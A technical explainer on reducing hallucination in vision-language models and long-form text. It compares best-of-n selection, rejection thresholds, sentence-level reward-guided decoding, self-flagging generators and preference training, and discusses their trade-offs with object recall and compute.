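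Even with a perfect scorer, selection can also lower the hallucination rate by returning descriptions that contain less information. Suppose half of a generator's captions mention 3 objects and half mention 10, and each mention has a 10% chance of being false. The short captions are free of false objects 73% of the time and the long ones 35% of the time. A scorer that picked at random among the error-free captions in a large pool would return a short one 68% of the time, even though length does not affect its scores. The average number of objects mentioned would fall from 6.5 to 5.3.

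Vague wording has a similar effect, and CHAIR would miss most of the lost detail.

Other ways of reducing hallucination often reduce coverage. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on three 7-billion-parameter models. All six intervene while the model is writing, and none is best-of-n. Lower hallucination scores (CHAIRs) tended to come with lower object recall (r = 0.73), and the pattern was similar on the AMBER benchmark (r = 0.70). Two of the methods preserved recall on the CHAIR test.

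The most detailed measurements come from Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, which studies trained models, not selection. Lee compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four versions that other researchers had trained on preference pairs to hallucinate less:

| Model | False object mentions (CHAIRi) | Object recall | Words per caption | Object types per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 89.7 | 3.2 |
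| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93.4 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 77.6 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75.1 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 83.5 | 2.8 |

All four trained versions made fewer errors and named fewer of the objects in the images. To separate the two effects, Lee made the original model stop earlier by raising the score of the token that ends a caption, until its recall matched that of each trained version. For RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, stopping early reproduced 58% to 86% of the reduction in CHAIRi across two sets of 500 images. Shorter captions cannot account for the remaining reduction, which was 4.3 to 5.0 percentage points for RLAIF-V.

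Caption length is a poor measure of recall. RLAIF-V's captions were longer than the original model's but named about one fewer type of object. When Lee got RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR to write more, at least 94% of the extra object mentions repeated types the caption had already named.

This matters when the RLAIF-V generator scores its own responses for best-of-n, because the training that shaped the score seems to have made captions with fewer types of object more likely. The responses it selected were slightly longer than ordinary ones, but Lee's result suggests that they could still have lower coverage. In a separate test, selection by GPT-4o raised coverage slightly, so selection doesn't always reduce it.

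A selection experiment should therefore report object recall for the selected, random and greedy captions of the same images, at each n. It should also compare the selected captions with greedy captions cut short to the same recall. This comparison takes little compute with Lee's method, because one greedy decoding run provides the captions for every stopping point. The experiment should also count the true details in each caption, since object recall doesn't change when "a blue jacket" becomes "a jacket".

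### When every response is bad

If all 16 descriptions of an image are false, best-of-n still returns the least bad one. The scores of a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons have no fixed zero, so they don't show that the returned description is false.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add the missing information by letting annotators reject all the responses they see. If the responses have scores R₁, …, R_J, the model of the annotators' choices is

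P(choose response i) = exp(Rᵢ)/(1 + Σ exp(Rⱼ)) and P(reject all) = 1/(1 + Σ exp(Rⱼ)).

If two responses score 1.0 and −0.5, annotators should choose the first 63% of the time, choose the second 14% and reject both 23%. Adding a constant to both scores would change the chance of rejection, so the data determine the zero point. A score above 0 means annotators would accept the response more often than reject it if they saw it alone.

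The model still makes errors, and a larger pool of bad responses is more likely to contain one that scores above 0 by mistake. Rho and Lee therefore generate the responses in small batches and raise the threshold as the total grows:

1. Draw a batch of responses and score them.
2. Compare the best score so far with the threshold for the total number of responses drawn.
3. If the score is above the threshold, return that response and stop.
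4. Otherwise draw another batch, up to a fixed limit.
5. If no response passes by then, decline to answer or hand the case to a person.

The thresholds come from hard prompts, on which the generator rarely produces anything acceptable. If F(τ) is the share of responses to these prompts that score at or below τ, the threshold τ for N responses satisfies F(τ)ᴺ = F(0). This keeps the chance that a hard prompt passes about the same for N responses as for one. For example, if 5% of responses to hard prompts score above 0, the threshold for 16 responses is the 99.7th percentile of those responses' scores.

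Rho and Lee tested the method on a small scale. A 270-million-parameter model continued film reviews, and a continuation was acceptable if a separate sentiment classifier rated it as positive. That classifier also generated the training labels, so no people were involved. The table compares ordinary best-of-32 with up to two batches of 16:

| Result | Best-of-32, threshold 0 | Two batches of 16, rising threshold |
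|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable responses accepted | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable responses rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Share of accepted responses that were acceptable | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| Share of acceptable responses accepted | 95.4% | 65.7% |

The counts for each method add up to 2,000, although the paper describes a test on 1,000 prompts. The method cut false acceptances by 70%, but it rejected about three additional acceptable responses for each false acceptance it avoided. That could be worthwhile for medical images but excessive for holiday photographs. With a fixed threshold of 0, the batches instead cut the average time from 8.0 to 6.2 seconds, but false acceptances rose slightly to 225.

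Positive sentiment is much easier to recognize than a false detail in a description of a photograph. For image descriptions, annotators would have to decide how many errors make a description unacceptable. If the reward model misses a recurring false object, any threshold that lets accurate descriptions pass would also let through descriptions containing that object.

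## Rejecting single sentences, or training the model instead

Best-of-n can remove a false sentence only by discarding the whole description that contains it. Two other uses of hallucination scores avoid drawing n complete responses. A program can check the text as the generator writes it and redraw only the part that fails. Developers can also train the generator, using either the scores or the human labels they are based on.

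### Redrawing one sentence at a time

Suppose a description has 10 sentences, each with an independent 80% chance of containing no false statements. The whole description has no false statements only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and a set of four complete descriptions includes at least one such description 37% of the time. Sampling four candidates for each sentence in turn generates the same amount of text. If a perfect scorer chooses among them, a sentence contains a false statement only when all four candidates do, which happens 0.16% of the time. The finished description therefore has no false statements 98% of the time.

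Real detectors make mistakes. Suppose one misses 20% of false sentences and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and the program redraws each flagged sentence until one passes. A draw passes 76% of the time, and 5.3% of the sentences that pass are false, so all ten sentences in a description are clean 58% of the time. Redrawing complete descriptions until one has no flagged sentence gives the same 58%, but it takes 15.6 descriptions on average, while redrawing single sentences takes the equivalent of 1.3. Under these assumptions, redrawing single sentences only reduces the amount of text generated, and higher accuracy requires a better detector.

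Correcting an error early may also prevent later ones. In captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that the share of false objects rose by an average of 0.35 percentage points from each phrase to the next. When they corrected phrases as the model wrote the caption, it rose by only 0.07 points. This result is consistent with early errors causing later ones, but does not prove it, because the program also corrected the later phrases directly.

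### Reward-guided decoding

Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, build image descriptions from selected sentences. Their program repeats these steps until the description ends:

1. Sample k candidates for the next sentence, given the image, the prompt and the text so far.
2. Add each candidate to the text so far and score the result.
3. Keep the candidate with the best score.

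If each candidate were a complete description, this would be ordinary best-of-n. The score is

s = w·r_hal + (1 − w)·r_rec,

where r_hal estimates freedom from hallucination, r_rec estimates object recall, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user can change for each request.

The hallucination score, r_hal, comes from PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that the researchers trained on pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry loss. They added the terms (r(y⁺) − 1)² and r(y⁻)² to the loss to pull the preferred response's score towards 1 and the rejected one's towards 0. This gives r_hal roughly the same range as r_rec.

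The recall score, r_rec, needs no new training. An object detector lists the objects in the image, and r_rec is the number of objects in the text that match the list, divided by the length of the list. The estimate is rough because, on COCO images, only 63% of the objects the detector reported were correct, and it found 56% of those present. The formula may also reward repetition, because it counts every matching mention unless the program removes duplicates.

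For example, suppose the text so far mentions the man and the bicycle in the street photograph from the first section, which contains six objects. One candidate is "A dog sits under a bench", with r_hal = 0.90 and r_rec = 0.67. Another mentions the dog and the bench too, but adds a car, a traffic light and a bus that isn't there, with r_hal = 0.50 and r_rec = 1. At w = 0.5 the scores are 0.78 and 0.75, so the program keeps the accurate sentence. At w = 0.25 they are 0.73 and 0.88, so it keeps the one with the bus.

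The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 30 candidates per sentence show the same trade-off:

| Method | COCO, false object mentions | COCO, captions with a false object | COCO, recall | AMBER, captions with a false object | AMBER, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 15.1% | 48.9% | 81.3% | 31.8% | 49.3% |
| w = 1 | 4.5% | 18.2% | 76.0% | 15.9% | 52.4% |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 22.5% | 78.6% | 25.4% | 60.8% |
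| w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 32.6% | 81.6% | 37.7% | 63.8% |
| w = 0 | 24.2% | 73.4% | 85.2% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

On COCO, w = 0.25 halved the share of false object mentions without lowering recall, so the improvement did not come from leaving objects out. On AMBER, the same weight produced more captions with a false object than greedy decoding did. Mañas and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of objects per image, since the detector found 21.4 on average in COCO images and 9.9 in AMBER images. A developer therefore needs to choose w using images like those the system will describe. (*HaloProbe*, a 2026 method that also keeps the best of several partial captions, has a similar weight.)

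Choosing among five candidates for each sentence produced a smaller share of false object mentions than best-of-30 with the same reward model, and generated about a sixth as much text. With equal numbers of candidates, both methods generate about the same amount of text. Choosing by sentence requires more scoring, but the scorer is smaller than the generator and needs only one pass per check.

The saving in computation does not reduce waiting time by as much, because best-of-n can write all its candidates in parallel from start to finish, whereas reward-guided decoding has to stop and compare candidates after every sentence. A caption took 6.8 seconds with 10 candidates per sentence and 14.8 seconds with 30, compared with 1.35 seconds for greedy decoding.

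When Mañas and colleagues added RLAIF-V's 83,000 pairs to the scorer's training data, the share of false object mentions at w = 0.5 rose from 5.3% to 7.8%. Yet the same dataset had produced one of the best scorers on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, which is further evidence that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how well a scorer selects outputs.

Incomplete text can get a low score just because it breaks off in the middle of a word or phrase. Checking at the end of each sentence avoids this problem. *STARS*, a method for aligning text models with human values, instead accepts or rejects segments with a fixed number of tokens, so its scorer must handle such breaks.

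If the scorer accepts a false sentence early, every later candidate includes it, so selection cannot remove the error. The generator may also build on it. In one of the paper's examples, greedy decoding called an otter a "brown bear" in the first sentence and mentioned "the bear" twice more. Best-of-n could have chosen a different description that began correctly.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues save computation by stopping the search once a phrase scores above a threshold. Their program tries up to five first tokens for each phrase. If none leads to a phrase that scores high enough, it penalizes words that the generator would also be likely to produce from a distorted image. This halved the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's object mentions that were false on AMBER, from 7.8% to 3.9%.

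In their results table, this method ranks ahead of reward-guided decoding, which is listed at 4.4%. However, the figures in the reward-guided decoding row match those that Mañas and colleagues report for a different generator, SmolVLM-2. With LLaVA-1.5-7B and w = 1, reward-guided decoding reached 3.4% and had higher coverage (52.4% compared with 48.2%).

### A generator that flags its own phrases

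REVERSE, the method in *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), trains the generator itself to end each key phrase with a "confident" or "unconfident" marker, so it needs no separate scorer. The training set has 1.3 million samples, based on LLaVA's own training data. Simple rules or GPT-4o-mini created the false answers by replacing a phrase with a wrong one, such as "a green glass bottle" in place of "a red plastic cup". These answers stop right after the "unconfident" marker.

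The loss is the usual one for predicting the next token, with a weight mᵢ on each token:

L = −Σ mᵢ · log P(yᵢ | image, prompt, earlier tokens).

The weight is 0 for the words of a false phrase and 1 for everything else, including the markers. The generator therefore learns to flag false phrases without learning to write them.

During writing, a program checks the probability of the "unconfident" marker at the end of each phrase. If it exceeds a threshold τ, the program backtracks:

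1. It returns to the end of the last confident phrase and redraws, raising the temperature by 0.1 per attempt, up to 0.5 above the starting value.
2. After 10 failed attempts, it returns to the last sentence boundary.
3. After 50 attempts in total, it gives the user the text with a warning that it contains an uncorrected hallucination.

The program can also add a hint listing the suspect phrases to the prompt. The default threshold for LLaVA is only 0.003, because the marker's probability is usually low even after a false phrase.

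On AMBER, the components had these effects on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Version | False object mentions | Captions with a false object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| After training | 7.2% | 36.3% | 53.2% |
| With redrawing | 6.0% | 30.5% | 51.0% |
| With redrawing and hints | 6.0% | 30.4% | 52.2% |

Training alone hardly changed the share of captions with a false object. Redrawing single phrases until one passed lowered that share by 5.8 points, but it also lowered coverage by 2.2 points. The hints restored about half of the lost coverage. Wu and colleagues call the redrawing step "rejection sampling", although it rejects single phrases rather than complete captions. The ablation has no best-of-n result for complete captions, so it doesn't show whether redrawing phrases works better than best-of-n.

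A false alarm can remove a true detail. With a stricter threshold of 0.0003, only 10.2% of captions contained a false object, but coverage fell to 26.9%, about half the original level. On HaloQuest, a set of difficult questions about images, the default threshold raised accuracy from 10.7% to 26.9% on questions whose answers were not in the image, but lowered it from 39.5% to 31.5% on questions about details that were hard to see.

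The marker also misses many errors. The program never backtracked in 37% of captions, yet 5.1% of the object mentions in these captions were false, compared with an average of 7.2%. If the program misses a false phrase, a later alarm in the same sentence may still cause it to redraw that phrase. Once the sentence is finished, the error stays, because the program never backtracks past the last sentence boundary.

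### Long text without images

Sentence-level rejection also works for text about facts. Li, Channing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, present a method called SHARS that can use any hallucination detector. Their version estimates how uncertain the model is about each claim, so it needs no web search or reference text. A summary on the website Papernotes gives the steps:

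1. The model writes a sentence, and the program splits it into claims.
2. For each claim, the model generates questions that the claim should answer, and then answers each question several times.
3. The program groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the entropy, −Σ p(C)·log p(C), where p(C) is the probability of group C. It rejects claims whose average entropy is above a threshold.
4. It keeps a sentence if all claims pass, discards it if none do, and otherwise has the model rewrite it using only the claims that passed.

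If ten equally weighted answers about a person's birth year all agree, the entropy is 0. If five give one year, three give another and two give a third, the entropy is 1.03.

The program keeps a rejected sentence in the context until the model has written the next one. This makes the model move on to a new point instead of rephrasing the rejected one.

Papernotes reports results for Qwen3-32B on FactScore, a test that checks individual facts in generated biographies. The method raised the share of supported facts from 52.4% with greedy decoding to 73.5%. It also raised the number of supported facts per text from 9.7 to 11.7, so it did not simply shorten the texts. The model answered 92.9% of the prompts, down from 99.5%. The method takes roughly 10 to 50 times as much computation as greedy decoding because it answers many questions about every sentence.

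This detector misses errors that the model makes consistently. If the model gives the same wrong birth year every time, the entropy is 0, and later sentences can build on the mistake. A run of false alarms near the start can also end a text that the model could have continued correctly, because the program stops after a fixed number of consecutive rejected sentences.

### Training on pairs and on spans

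DPO trains the generator itself on pairs of responses. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β·log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β·log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))),

where π is the generator in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original and β is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β·log(π/π₀) as the reward. At the start of training both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the loss falls to 0.41.

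Choosing the pairs with a reward model may add little. In the October 2026 test by Li, Fan and colleagues, pairs of high- and low-scoring responses did little better than random pairs.

Comparing whole responses also gives an imprecise training signal. If the preferred description contains a small error, the loss tends to make that error more likely along with the rest of the text, and it tends to make true statements in the rejected description less likely.

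Fine-grained DPO (FDPO), which Gunjal and colleagues tested alongside best-of-n, avoids this by training on the marked spans directly, so it needs no pairs. For a span y that follows the text x (the image, the prompt and everything written so far), let

r = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)).

The loss is −log σ(βr) if the span is accurate and −log σ(−βr) if it is inaccurate, so it falls when accurate spans become more likely and inaccurate ones less likely. The version that skips analysis spans works better. One pass over a description gives the loss for all its spans.

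Suppose annotators marked "red jacket" as inaccurate. With β = 0.5, the value used in the paper, halving the probability of this span lowers its loss from 0.69 to 0.53, and doubling it raises the loss to 0.88. Separate losses push up the probabilities of the true words around the span. The probability taken from "red jacket" goes to other continuations, some of which may also be false, so FDPO does not teach the generator that the jacket is blue.

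In the human evaluation, FDPO was about as accurate as best-of-16 but less accurate than best-of-64. Gunjal and colleagues explain the gap by noting that best-of-n can select from anything the generator can write, while FDPO learns only from the descriptions in its training set.

### When training pays

Best-of-n requires extra compute every time the model responds to a prompt, while training requires it only once. Gunjal and colleagues call best-of-n "prohibitively slow" for real-world use, though its speed depends on how many answers are sampled for each prompt.

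As a rough guide, training on a token takes three times as much computation as running the model on it. Gunjal and colleagues trained for at most five passes over the data. Five passes over M-HalDetect's 12,800 training descriptions, plus one pass of the original model for comparison, would take about as much computation as generating 205,000 descriptions. In the earlier example, best-of-16 with a scorer as large as the generator took extra computation for each answer equal to generating 8.5 responses. Training would therefore take less computation overall after about 24,000 answers. The break-even point is actually earlier, because the reward model also needs training. Annotation does not affect the comparison, since both methods learned from the same labels.

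A website that describes thousands of photographs a day would therefore save computation by training the model, while someone with 2,000 photographs to caption would not. Selection is the only option when developers cannot change the generator's weights. It is also convenient when they replace the generator often, because they can keep the same scorer, as Mañas and colleagues did with three generators.

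Training can match sentence-level selection in accuracy. These results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER:

| Method | False object mentions | Captions with a false object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 7.6–7.8% | 31.8–36.4% | 49.3–51.0% |
| Reward-guided decoding, w = 1, 30 candidates per sentence | 3.4% | 15.9% | 52.4% |
| REVERSE, τ = 0.003 | 6.0% | 30.4% | 52.2% |
| DPO with RLAIF-V pairs | 2.9% | 16.0% | 50.2% |

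Mañas and colleagues conclude that their method, reward-guided decoding, consistently beats fine-tuned models, but they did not compare it with RLAIF-V. Zhang, Bai and colleagues report figures for RLAIF-V that are about as good, and RLAIF-V needs only one response per image. Reward-guided decoding seems to preserve more detail on COCO. It lowered object recall by 5 points at w = 1, while training with RLAIF-V lowered recall by 12 points in Lee's measurements, although the two tests may have used different images.

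Developers can also combine the two approaches. Mañas and colleagues applied reward-guided decoding to Llama-3.2-Vision, which had already gone through DPO, and the share of COCO captions with a false object still fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. For text, Papernotes reports that SHARS raised the share of supported facts from 53.1% to 80.6% in a model already trained for factual accuracy.

*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses search to produce training data. The generator explores different continuations sentence by sentence and estimates the probability that each sentence is free of hallucination. A complete response receives a reward for quality only if it contains no hallucination. Because the compute-heavy search happens during training, users wait for only one response.
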